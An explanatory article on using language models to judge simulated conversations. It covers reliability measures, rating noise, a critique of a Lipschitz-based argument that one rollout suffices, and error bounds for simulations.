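# Language models as judges of simulated conversations: how reliable the ratings are and how noisy one simulation is

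## What happens when a language model rates a simulated conversation?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of a person and a conversation so far, it can write that person's next line, so two models, or two copies of the same one, can carry on a whole conversation without a human. Researchers then give the transcript to another language model, called the judge, and ask for a rating. This costs much less than recruiting people, and it produces scores for conversations that have no single right answer to check against.

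Developers use the method to test AI assistants on simulated users. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers question simulated study participants. Safety researchers use it to look for failures that take many turns to appear. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents holding confidential facts talk for up to 60 turns and had a judge search the record for leaks. Researchers also use it to predict how two people would get on. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) simulated speed dates and asked a model to rate each couple's compatibility from 0 to 10.

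### From two personas to one number

In an invented example, Mara, a 34-year-old nurse who works nights and sleeps until noon, meets Deniz, a 29-year-old trumpet teacher who practises at home, for coffee to see whether they could share a flat. Each has a persona (a paragraph of description) and a private goal. Mara wants to find out how quiet the flat would be, and Deniz wants to move in before the end of the month. The personas, goals and situation make up the scenario, which is the fixed starting point of the simulation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *SOTOPIA*. Characters could not see each other's goals, conversations lasted at most 20 turns, and each character received a score from 0 to 10 for how far it achieved its goal.

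Mara and Deniz get ten turns, five lines each. The definition of a turn varies between papers; in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), nine turns make eighteen responses. At every turn, a model receives its persona, its goal and everything said so far. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the line is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable piece, while at 1 it draws at random according to the computed probabilities. *SOTOPIA* ran the speakers at 1 to get varied conversations and the judge at 0 to keep the scoring stable.

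In one run of the scenario, Deniz might mention the trumpet at turn 4. Mara asks about hours, they agree on afternoons, and they part on good terms. In a second run, turn 4 may be about cooking. The chat is pleasant, but the trumpet never comes up and Mara learns nothing about noise. In a third, the trumpet comes up only in turn 10, when no turns are left to work anything out. All three rollouts, or complete runs, use the same scenario, but each line builds on the lines before it, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the conversation.

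The judge then receives the two personas, the transcript and a rubric, or written scoring instructions. A score of 0 means the two could not share a flat, 5 means they would manage with regular friction, and 10 means they would live together easily. The judge writes a few sentences of reasoning about the first rollout and gives it a 7.

Real rubrics are often more elaborate. The judge in *ToolTurns* (2026) scores an assistant's dialogue on five aspects, one at a time, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The total is a weighted sum of these scores. Correctness has a weight of 0.30, so a one-step change in its score changes the total by 0.075. YS and colleagues have their judge fill in a structured form about who disclosed what to whom rather than give an overall score, and fixed formulas turn the entries into scores.

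Researchers also choose what the judge sees. In the speed dates, each speaker writes a private thought and a public reply, and the observer gets only the replies. YS and colleagues instead give the judge every agent's list of secrets and sharing rules along with the transcript. For spoken conversation, a transcript may not match what a listener hears. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), the judge read the speakers' text while human experts heard the audio, so they rated different content in the few runs where speech and text diverged.

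So the same ten lines could have received a score other than 7. On a second reading, the judge may give more weight to Mara's hesitation and score the conversation 6. Another company's model may give lower scores throughout. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), a paper on simulated therapy sessions, the winner depended heavily on which model judged. The table shows invented scores for five rollouts of the Mara and Deniz scenario. Judge A rates each transcript twice, and judge B rates it once.

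| Rollout | Judge A, first reading | Judge A, second reading | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is a different conversation. Judge A's two columns are separate readings of the same transcripts, so their closeness shows how repeatable the judge's ratings are. Judge B reads the same transcripts and rates them two points lower on average. A study that runs each scenario once and judges it once has only the top left cell. Shang and colleagues defend the single run by assuming that people decide consistently at critical moments, so chance has little effect on those decisions. A separate assumption about the judge, the Lipschitz condition, limits how far a small change in the transcript can move the rating.

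### Who rates, and what gets rated

A judge that took no part in the conversation is an observer. A participant can also be the judge. For example, after the coffee, the model that played Mara can rate how the meeting went, with her persona and private goal still in its instructions. An observer may never have been given that goal. An observer can also rate on a participant's behalf, which is easy to confuse with the participant's own rating. In the main text of *Love First, Know Later*, an observer model takes each participant's perspective in turn, whereas in the appendix each agent rates its own date.

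Ratings can depend on whether the judge took part in the conversation or only observed it. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) simulated conversations between friends and between romantic partners. The model that opened each conversation rated how well its partner had understood it and whether it would want to continue. Outside judges rated the replies, the distance between the speakers and the progress they made. Participants rated friendships higher, while observers rated romances higher. Zhou, Guan and Zhang suggest that this may be because observers judge the visible quality of the replies, while participants judge by what they expected of the relationship. But the two groups also used different metrics, so the contrast is not purely due to their standpoints.

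When real people take part, a participant rating is what they report. Ivey and colleagues asked their human interviewees how comfortable they had been. The simulated interviewees did not fill in this survey, so the study used a judge's rating of the transcript instead. The comfort comparison is therefore between participants' own reports and an observer's ratings.

The 7 for Mara and Deniz is a pointwise rating, a score for one transcript taken alone. In pairwise rating, the judge reads two transcripts, say Mara with Deniz and Mara with another candidate, and picks the better one. The work of pairwise rating grows with the square of the number of things compared, as *SCAN* (2025) points out. Ten candidates need ten pointwise ratings but 45 comparisons if each is compared with every other once. Papers disagree about which method is more trustworthy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues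 that "which is better" is the better-posed question for a judge, while *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) presents evidence that irrelevant surface features sway pairwise choices more easily than pointwise scores.

A judge can give the whole transcript one score or rate each turn, in which case the researcher adds or averages the ratings. Suppose Mara says at turn 3 that morning practice would be fine and at turn 9 that she needs silence until noon. Each line is plausible by itself, so only a judge that sees both can catch the contradiction. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this point about simulated witnesses used to train lawyers, whose believable single answers do not show that they behave believably under long questioning. However, a single score for the whole transcript does not show where the conversation went wrong.

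Many designs mix the two. Ivey and colleagues cut interviews into ten-turn excerpts, had the judge rate each for qualities such as coherence, and averaged the ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) combines an overall rating with a turn-by-turn count of particular behaviours. The judge in *RankJudge* (2026) compares two entire conversations and must also name the round with the worst reply. The choice between scoring and comparing is independent of the choice between single turns and whole conversations, and *InterMT* (2025) uses all four combinations.

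### Random and systematic error

Judge A's first readings in the table are 7, 4, 8, 5 and 6, with a mean of 6. The usual measure of their spread is the variance, which is the sum of the scores' squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores.

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) = (1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.5

The square root of the variance, about 1.6 points, is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores. When several independent sources contribute to the spread, their variances add, so a researcher can split the total into variance components, such as one for the rollout and one for the judge's reading.

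Random error varies each time with no preferred direction, so averaging reduces it. The mean of n independent scores has a variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single score. With s² at 2.5, the average of five rollouts has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rollouts.

Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so averaging more rollouts makes the result more precise without removing the error. If judge B is two points stricter than judge A, it will still be about two points stricter after five thousand rollouts. We can't tell from the scores alone whether B is too strict or A too lenient. A judge's offset is its average difference from the panel's mean score, so in a panel of just these two, A's offset is +1 and B's is −1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen,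 2019) likewise notes that a fixed bias in a clinical measurement method remains however many patients are measured.

The simulated speakers can also be a source of error. Ivey and colleagues observed that simulated interviewees tended to say outright that a topic made them uncomfortable, while real interviewees more often kept quiet and reported their discomfort afterwards. If an interviewer program reacts to such remarks, its task will be easier in every simulated rollout than with real people.

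How much a systematic error matters depends on what the ratings are used for. If a judge takes two points off everyone, the candidates stay in the same order, and for choosing a flatmate the order may be all that matters. The order can change, though, if the judge takes points off only the blunt speakers.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes the reliability of a medical test as its ability to tell patients apart. Reliability therefore depends on the group being rated as well as the judge. The same random error that hardly matters when pairs of flatmates are very different can hide the differences between pairs who are nearly alike.

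The intraclass correlation expresses this share as a number. Liljequist and colleagues treat each score as a sum of the overall mean, the true deviation of the thing rated, the bias of the rater, and noise. Write the variances of the last three as σ²ᵣ, σ²_c and σ²ᵥ. There are then two versions of the coefficient:

absolute agreement = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + σ²_c + σ²ᵥ)

consistency = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ)

Suppose judge A rates three pairs of flatmates 5, 7 and 9, and judge B rates the same pairs 3, 5 and 7. The variance between pairs is 4, the variance between the judges' means (7 and 5) is 2, and there is no noise. Consistency is 4/4 = 1, because both sets of ratings have the same order and the same gaps. Absolute agreement is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Consistency is enough for a user who only ranks the pairs. A user who accepts every pair scoring 6 or more needs absolute agreement, because two pairs pass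 with judge A's ratings and only one with judge B's.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a judge ranks five pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a human rater ranks the same pairs 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences d between the ranks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, ignoring sign, and without ties the formula is

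ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

For verdicts in categories, such as "leak" or "no leak", the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. But two raters who answered at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for that, with pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each category:

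κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.69. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when one category is rare. If two judges each flag five transcripts out of a hundred as leaks, with no overlap, they agree on 90% of the transcripts, but kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

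Validity is the separate question of whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, which for Mara and Deniz is how two such people would actually live together. A judge could return a 7 on every reading, and every other judge could agree, even if real flatmates like them quarrelled within a week. Agreement with human raters does not establish validity either if the humans read the same simulated transcript. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, language models wrote texts in the role of people with different degrees of ADHD, and five psychologists rated a sample of the texts for comparison with the model's ratings. As the paper points out, this comparison checks whether the model and the psychologists apply the rating form alike, not whether the personas resemble people with ADHD.

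## Is one simulated conversation enough if the judge is "Lipschitz"?

Shang and colleagues offer a proof that one simulated conversation per couple can be enough, which would leave researchers little reason to run repeated rollouts. The proof fails as written, but a weaker version of the result holds. The proof assumes that a few moments decide how a relationship turns out, that people act predictably at those moments, and that the judge gives similar conversations similar ratings (the Lipschitz condition).

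### The argument for a single rollout

The method starts with real couples' questionnaire answers and whether the two people matched. A language model turns each person's answers into a persona of 300 to 500 words. Shang and colleagues treat a person as a policy, which in reinforcement learning (the study of how programs learn from rewards) means a rule that gives the probability of every possible action in every situation. Nobody can observe a real person's policy, π*, so they substitute π̂, the policy of a language model with the persona in its instructions.

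After the simulated date there are three ratings, r₁ and r₂ from the two participants' points of view and r₃ from an outside observer. A weighted sum turns them into one compatibility score:

R̂ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

The researchers fit the weights to couples whose outcomes they know. For example, with invented weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, ratings of 6, 8 and 7 give a score of 7.

Simulating years of a relationship would be impractical, so Shang and colleagues add two hypotheses. The sparse-rewards hypothesis is that only a few critical moments, such as a conflict over a career move, affect the outcome. The deterministic-decisions hypothesis is that people decide consistently at those moments, meaning that the entropy of their policy, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are, stays below a small number δ. Shang and colleagues support both hypotheses with psychological research, for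 example on how newlyweds handle conflict. Such research can show that critical moments predict outcomes, but it does not give a value for δ.

### The error bound, line by line

A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. In the definition that Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use for neural networks, a number L is a Lipschitz bound for f if

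|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for all inputs x and y, where d is the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L.

We can measure the distance between two versions of the ten-line conversation between Mara and Deniz by counting the lines that differ. An invented judge gives the original a 7, a version with one line changed a 6.5, and a version with the same change and three other lines changed a 4. The ratings differ by 0.5 points per line between the original and the first edited version, 0.75 (3 points over four lines) between the original and the second, and 0.83 (2.5 points over three lines) between the two edited versions. For these three transcripts, L is the largest of these ratios, 0.83. The judge's overall constant would be the largest such ratio over all possible pairs of transcripts.

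The proof compares the simulated conversation, τ, with the one that the real couple would have had, τ*. Write r and r* for the judge's three ratings of each. The opening step is the Lipschitz condition itself:

‖r − r*‖ ≤ L_obs · d(τ, τ*)

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The next step limits the distance between the conversations:

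d(τ, τ*) ≤ C_ε · k · ε + C_δ · δ

Here k is the number of critical moments, and C_ε and C_δ are constants. The policy error, ε, is the largest difference, across all situations and actions, between the simulated person's probability of taking an action and the real person's. The ε term accounts for simulated people behaving unlike the real ones, and the δ term accounts for the randomness of a single rollout. Shang and colleagues assert this inequality without deriving it, and it is the weakest step.

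The rest is algebra. The score is a weighted sum of the ratings, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its error is at most the length of the weights times the length of the rating error:

|R̂ − R*| = |w · (r − r*)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖r − r*‖ ≤ L_ε·ε + L_δ·δ

where L_ε = ‖w‖ · L_obs · C_ε · k and L_δ = ‖w‖ · L_obs · C_δ.

The paper gives no value for any of the constants, so the numbers in this example are invented. The example uses the weights above, which have a length of 0.58, and a judge with L_obs = 0.83. It assumes six critical moments, both C constants equal to 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The conversations are then at most 6 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.4 lines apart, the ratings differ by at most 0.33, and the score is off by at most 0.19 points. An error that small would be excellent for a single rollout.

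The "true" score R* is only the score that the same judge, with the same weights, would give to the real conversation. Even a correct proof would not show whether that score matches how the couple get on.

### The distance between two transcripts

A Lipschitz constant has no meaning without a distance, but Shang and colleagues describe d only as a distance between interaction trajectories. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the usual definition is for lists of numbers and does not directly apply to text. It suggests the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The same count works for tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

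Suppose the distance between two transcripts is the number of changed tokens. Different transcripts are then at least 1 apart, and ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 differ by at most 10, so every judge using that scale satisfies the condition with L = 10. This is true even of a judge that gives each new transcript a random rating and repeats that rating whenever it sees the same transcript. Two rollouts of one scenario can easily differ by 300 tokens, and the condition then allows their ratings to differ by 3,000 points. The scale already limits the difference to 10, so calling the judge Lipschitz adds no further limit.

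Counting the tokens that differ also misses differences in meaning. "I could live with the trumpet" and "I couldn't live with the trumpet" differ by one word. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) raises this problem for programs and mathematical proofs, where changing one token can make a correct answer wrong. It concludes that a yes-or-no checker is not Lipschitz in token space. Such a checker is in fact Lipschitz with L = 1, for the same reason as above, but this constant is just as uninformative. The paper instead assumes smoothness with respect to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

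Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) measured a condition of this kind in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, a study of how much each Amazon review contributes to a summary. A language model scored the summaries in whole numbers from 0 to 10. They compared the difference in score between adding one review and adding another with the distance between the two reviews' embeddings. Below a distance of 0.4, the scores differed by at most 2.5 times the distance in more than 95% of cases. If each score is a single whole number, the scores in those cases were identical, because 2.5 times a distance below 0.4 is less than one point.

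This is evidence that similar texts tend to get similar scores. But a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of texts, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute the remaining few per cent to randomness in the model's scoring. When the reviews were far apart, the differences in score ranged from small to large. Two rollouts that take different courses are more like the distant reviews than the close ones.

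Computing the Lipschitz constant from the network itself does not help much either. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) did this for convolutional text classifiers, which are much simpler than modern language models. On a collection of news texts, the method could guarantee a correct label after any one-character edit for 38.8% of the texts, and after any two such edits for 13.9%.

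Self-attention, a standard component of the transformers used as language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Newhouse and colleagues trained modified transformers that do have a finite bound. One with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The network's internal values stayed far from that worst case, so the bound is very loose and doesn't show that the network is erratic. Editing transcripts and having the judge rate them again is a more practical way to measure its sensitivity.

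### Scores that jump and judges that vary

Two copies of the same transcript are at distance zero, so a Lipschitz judge has to give them the same rating. In the invented table for Mara and Deniz, judge A rated the first rollout 7 on one reading and 6 on the next, so it is not Lipschitz for any value of L.

Rounding causes a similar problem even if the judge always gives the same conversation the same rating. If an edit moves the embedding by 0.01 and the rating drops from 7 to 6, the ratio of rating change to embedding change is 100. A smaller edit that crosses the same threshold would make the ratio larger. The divorce prompt in Shang and colleagues' study specifies one decimal place, which makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them.

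A better approach is to treat the judge's rating as a probability distribution over possible scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that the usual procedure keeps only the most probable score, and recommends using the expected score instead, which is the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a transcript a 7 with probability 0.51 and a 6 with probability 0.49, and a tiny edit swaps the two probabilities. The most probable score falls from 7 to 6, while the expected score falls only from 6.51 to 6.49.

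In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, a study of how language models choose tokens, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) tested a Lipschitz condition on distributions. They slightly altered 100 prompts and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed and how much the log-likelihood of the model's continuation (the logarithm of the probability of that text) changed. The ratio of the second change to the first was below about 1.5 in 95% of cases. They warn that the condition may fail for scores that jump, and a judge's whole-number rating is such a score.

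The Lipschitz condition is therefore plausible for expected scores, meaning the judge's average over many readings of the same transcript. If the judge scores each transcript only once, the bound needs an extra term for the judge's own randomness.

### Unlikely decisions can still have large effects

The deterministic-decisions hypothesis has a different weakness. For a choice whose options have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

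H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

in units called nats. A certain choice has an entropy of 0 and a coin toss has 0.69. An entropy of 0.5 nats corresponds to a two-way choice of about 80/20. Evans and colleagues prove that the most likely option always has a probability of at least e^(−H), which is 0.61 here. With exactly 0.5 nats the guarantee is better than that, because spreading the remaining probability over more options would raise the entropy. The 80/20 split is the least predictable case.

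If a simulation has six independent choices, each with an 80% chance of the typical option and a 20% chance of the atypical one, the chance that all six are typical is 0.8⁶ = 0.26. There is therefore a 74% chance of at least one atypical choice. Six is a reasonable number, since the couples in the divorce simulation went through six rounds over three critical events. The table shows how the chance of at least one atypical choice falls as decisions become more predictable.

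| Entropy of each choice (nats) | Split | Chance of at least one atypical decision in six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80/20 | 74% |
| 0.33 | 90/10 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 95/5 | 26% |
| 0.06 | 99/1 | 6% |

The real conversation depends on chance too. If the real couple makes each decision with 80/20 odds, even a perfect simulation matches their choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and it matches all six choices only 10% of the time.

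The proof fails because low entropy makes an atypical decision rare without limiting its effect on the rating. Suppose Mara accepts the trumpet with probability 0.99, and the judge rates the conversation 8 if she accepts and 2 if she refuses. About one rollout in a hundred will be six points away from the typical result. If she accepts with probability 0.999, such rollouts are ten times rarer but still six points off. The largest possible error stays at six as δ shrinks towards zero, so no fixed L_δ can make L_δ·δ an upper bound on the error of every rollout.

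Lowering the temperature does not solve this, because it can make the simulation more consistent but less like the real Mara. If the simulated Mara always accepts, her entropy is zero and every rollout has the same outcome. But if the real Mara would accept only 80% of the time, the policy error ε is now 0.2.

### One line can change the rest

The proof adds up one error for each critical moment, which assumes that the conversation returns to its normal course in between. But a line that isn't critical can prevent a later critical moment from happening. In the earlier example, a chance remark about cooking at turn 4 meant that Mara never heard about the trumpet.

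*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) studied how much a model's final answer depends on a single token. GPT-3.5, now an old model, wrote one answer to each question. At every token in that answer, the researchers substituted each alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and let the model finish the text 30 times from there. In one question about an actress, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote the name Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning. After that, it settled on Mia Sara.

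Many such forks were individually improbable, but their chances added up. Bigelow and colleagues also had the model write short stories with two possible endings. On average, the model had only a 27% chance of finishing a story without sampling a token that sharply changed the odds of the endings.

In a dialogue, the change can also affect the other speaker. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogue between personas, describes how one speaker's departure from its role enters the text the other speaker responds to and can lead that speaker to depart in the same way. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how interaction changes the size of an effect by having models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other,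 rewriting the same persona in a more descriptive format cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, a fall of 75 percentage points. Against four fixed strategies, the same rewrite changed cooperation by 27 points on average.

Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers introduced this difference on purpose, so the experiment tests how differences spread. It does not measure how often they arise by chance, or how much rollouts vary when nobody changes the set-up.

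*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a formula for growth of this kind in a simpler setting, where each step follows from the last without any randomness. If every step adds an error of at most e, and L is the factor by which an existing difference can grow at each step, then the difference after t steps is at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

After ten steps, this comes to about 2e if L is 0.5, 10e if L is 1, and 113e if L is 1.5. Conversations stay close together if they tend to correct chance differences, but can end up far apart if they build on each one. Shang and colleagues' bound has no term for this growth, unless the unspecified constant C_ε includes it.

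### A bound that would hold

A valid bound doesn't need the Lipschitz condition if it compares averages over many conversations instead of two individual transcripts. Reinforcement learning has a standard result of this type, the simulation lemma. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the distance between the two distributions of whole sequences limits the difference in expected score, and that this distance comes from the errors at each step.

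The lemma needs a stricter measure of policy error than ε. Suppose the real Mara has 1,000 equally likely ways of saying hello, and the simulated Mara has 1,000 different ones, also equally likely. No greeting's probability differs by more than 0.001, so ε is 0.001, even though the two never use the same greeting. Low entropy rules this out at the critical moments, but not in the small talk that leads up to them. The stricter measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the differences in probability. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, so it is 1 for the two sets of greetings.

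Let vₜ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and the real speaker's next line at turn t, whatever was said before. For a judge with a scale from 0 to 10 and a conversation of T turns,

|average rating of simulated conversations − average rating of real ones| ≤ 10 · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T)

With ten turns and a distance of 0.02 at each, the averages differ by at most 2 points. With a distance of 0.2 at each turn, the formula gives a limit of 20 points, which is useless because it exceeds the ten-point scale. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) attributes this kind of excess to counting more than 100% of the probability, and avoids it by tracking how the probabilities drift apart at each step. In this example, the chance that the two conversations are still identical after ten turns is at least 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, so the averages differ by at most 8.9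 points, which is correct but still of little use. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that a better proof cannot remove the dependence on length, so any improvement has to come from better simulators.

Longer conversations are a bigger problem when the judge rates every turn and the researcher adds up the ratings. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two kinds of error. The simulator may respond wrongly in a given situation, or the simulation may already have drifted into a different one. The upper bound on the drift grows with every step, so the bound on the total error can grow with the square of the conversation's length. The bound in *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) contains such a squared term.

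All of this concerns averages, and a single rollout can be far from the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan use for their own sampling error, gives a guarantee for any scores with a fixed range. With probability 1 − η, the mean of n independent ratings from 0 to 10 is within

10 · √(ln(2/η) / 2n)

of the long-run average. For one rollout and 95% confidence, this is 13.6 points, more than the whole scale. Getting within one point takes 185 rollouts. This is the price of assuming nothing about the spread. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points, as in the invented table for Mara and Deniz, about ten rollouts are enough. The number of rollouts a study needs therefore depends on the spread, and one rollout per scenario cannot reveal it.

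Adding the two limits gives a repaired bound: with probability at least 1 − η, the mean of n rollouts differs from the average rating of real conversations by at most

10 · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) + 10 · √(ln(2/η) / 2n)

If the judge scores each transcript once and the scores are independent, the square-root term also covers the judge's randomness. More rollouts shrink only that term, so the systematic error from the simulated speakers remains.

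The two hypotheses about critical moments can still improve on this. If only six decisions affect the rating and each is at least 99% predictable, a single rollout follows the typical course in at least 94% of cases. The expected rating is then at most 0.6 points from the typical one, because there is at most a 6% chance of an error of up to 10 points. If each decision instead splits 80/20, the same calculation gives a limit of 7.4 points. A single rollout can therefore be enough, with high probability, when the decisions are highly predictable, but researchers would first have to show that they are.

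The second half of the theorem is about stable matchings, in which no two people prefer each other to their assigned partners. The argument is that small enough score errors don't change anyone's ranking of candidates, and so don't change the matching. The proof's reason for calling the stable matching unique is that nobody is indifferent between two candidates. That is not enough in general, but it is enough if both members of every pair rank each other by one shared score.

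### The dating and divorce experiments

Shang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first comes from speed-dating events held between 2002 and 2004, with 552 participants and 8,378 records of four-minute dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the personas, and Mistral-Nemo played the daters at a temperature of 0.6. The second dataset covers 170 married or divorced couples who answered 54 questions on topics such as trust and conflict. For these couples, another model described a crisis, such as a job offer 2,000 miles away, and updated the circumstances after the simulated spouses reacted.

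The paper reports two measures, F1 and AUC. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are correct with the share of real matches that the method finds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper mainly compares the method with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that predicts the outcome directly from the questionnaire answers.

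| Data | Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, information from before the date | Observer's rating of the simulation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Three ratings combined | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | Similarity of profiles | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Divorce | Observer's rating of the simulation | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On speed dating, the observer and logistic regression performed almost equally well. The theorem's score, which combines three ratings, did worse than the observer alone. When the researchers added information from during the date, the observer's F1 stayed at 0.67, while logistic regression's fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Extra information should not make a method worse, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little here.

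Even the 0.67 is hard to interpret, because the paper does not give the share of matches in its test set. If half the pairs were matches, a program that always answered "match" would be right half the time, find every match and score an F1 of 0.67. MathWorks' *speed dating experiment* (2017) reports a median match rate of about 13% among participants in the original speed-dating data. At that rate, always answering "match" would give an F1 of 0.23. But a method with an AUC of 0.60 would be unlikely to reach 0.67 at such a low match rate, so the share of matches in the test set was probably closer to half.

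The experiments also don't isolate what the simulated conversation contributes. The speed-dating observer read both personas along with the transcript, and the paper doesn't compare it with a judge that read only the personas. In the divorce task, the observer also saw the couple's answers to all 54 survey questions and ten reference couples with known outcomes. Logistic regression on the survey answers alone separated the married from the divorced couples almost perfectly. The observer's 0.90 could therefore come largely from the survey, and it is lower than the 0.95 obtained from the survey without any simulation.

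The paper reports neither a value for L nor the spread of ratings across repeated simulations of the same couple. Simulating even ten of the couples ten times each would have shown whether the spouses make the same decisions at the critical moments every time.

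## Does a judge give the same transcript the same rating twice?

A judge that reads the same transcript twice usually gives similar, but not always identical, ratings. How often the ratings differ depends on the model, its settings and how close the decision is. Averages over hundreds of transcripts barely change between readings, so a study's overall results can be stable even if many individual ratings change.

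### Why identical input gives different scores

The simplest cause of differing ratings is sampling, since a judge at a temperature above 0 samples its score from a probability distribution. If the probability of a 7 is 0.6 and that of a 6 is 0.4, two ratings of the same transcript will differ 48% of the time.

Reasoning written before the score adds to this. If judge A's sentences about Mara and Deniz dwell on Mara's hesitation, a 6 follows almost automatically. If they dwell on the friendly goodbye, a 7 does. The variance of the score therefore has two parts:

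total variance = average variance after a given piece of reasoning + variance between the average scores that different pieces of reasoning lead to

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the first part, the spread of a judge's probabilities over the possible scores. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, the average standard deviation was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 after written reasoning. They used only one piece of reasoning per answer, so these figures leave out the second part, the variation between one piece of reasoning and another. A judge can put almost all its probability on one score after each piece of reasoning and still give different scores on different readings.

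Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but it doesn't make the computation exactly repeatable. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, explains that graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. The order matters because computers round each result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, while adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller and matter only when two words are almost equally probable. This can happen when a transcript is on the border between a 6 and a 7, or early in the judge's reasoning, where a different word can change the rest of the text.

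Server settings can reduce this noise, but not under all conditions. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of humour in conversations, tested a setting that is supposed to make results independent of how the server groups requests. The setting cut the noise between back-to-back repeats by a factor of 10.7, but made no difference with 200 requests running at once. *M-GATE* also notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0.

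The provider can also replace the model without changing its name. Ratings collected on the same afternoon probably come from the same model, but ratings collected six months apart may not. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 essay-scoring models, therefore treats version changes as a separate question from repeated scoring. Researchers can guard against unannounced updates by requesting a dated version of the model. An automated count in *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that 39% of papers that used a judge to compare systems did this, although a human coder with a looser standard counted more.

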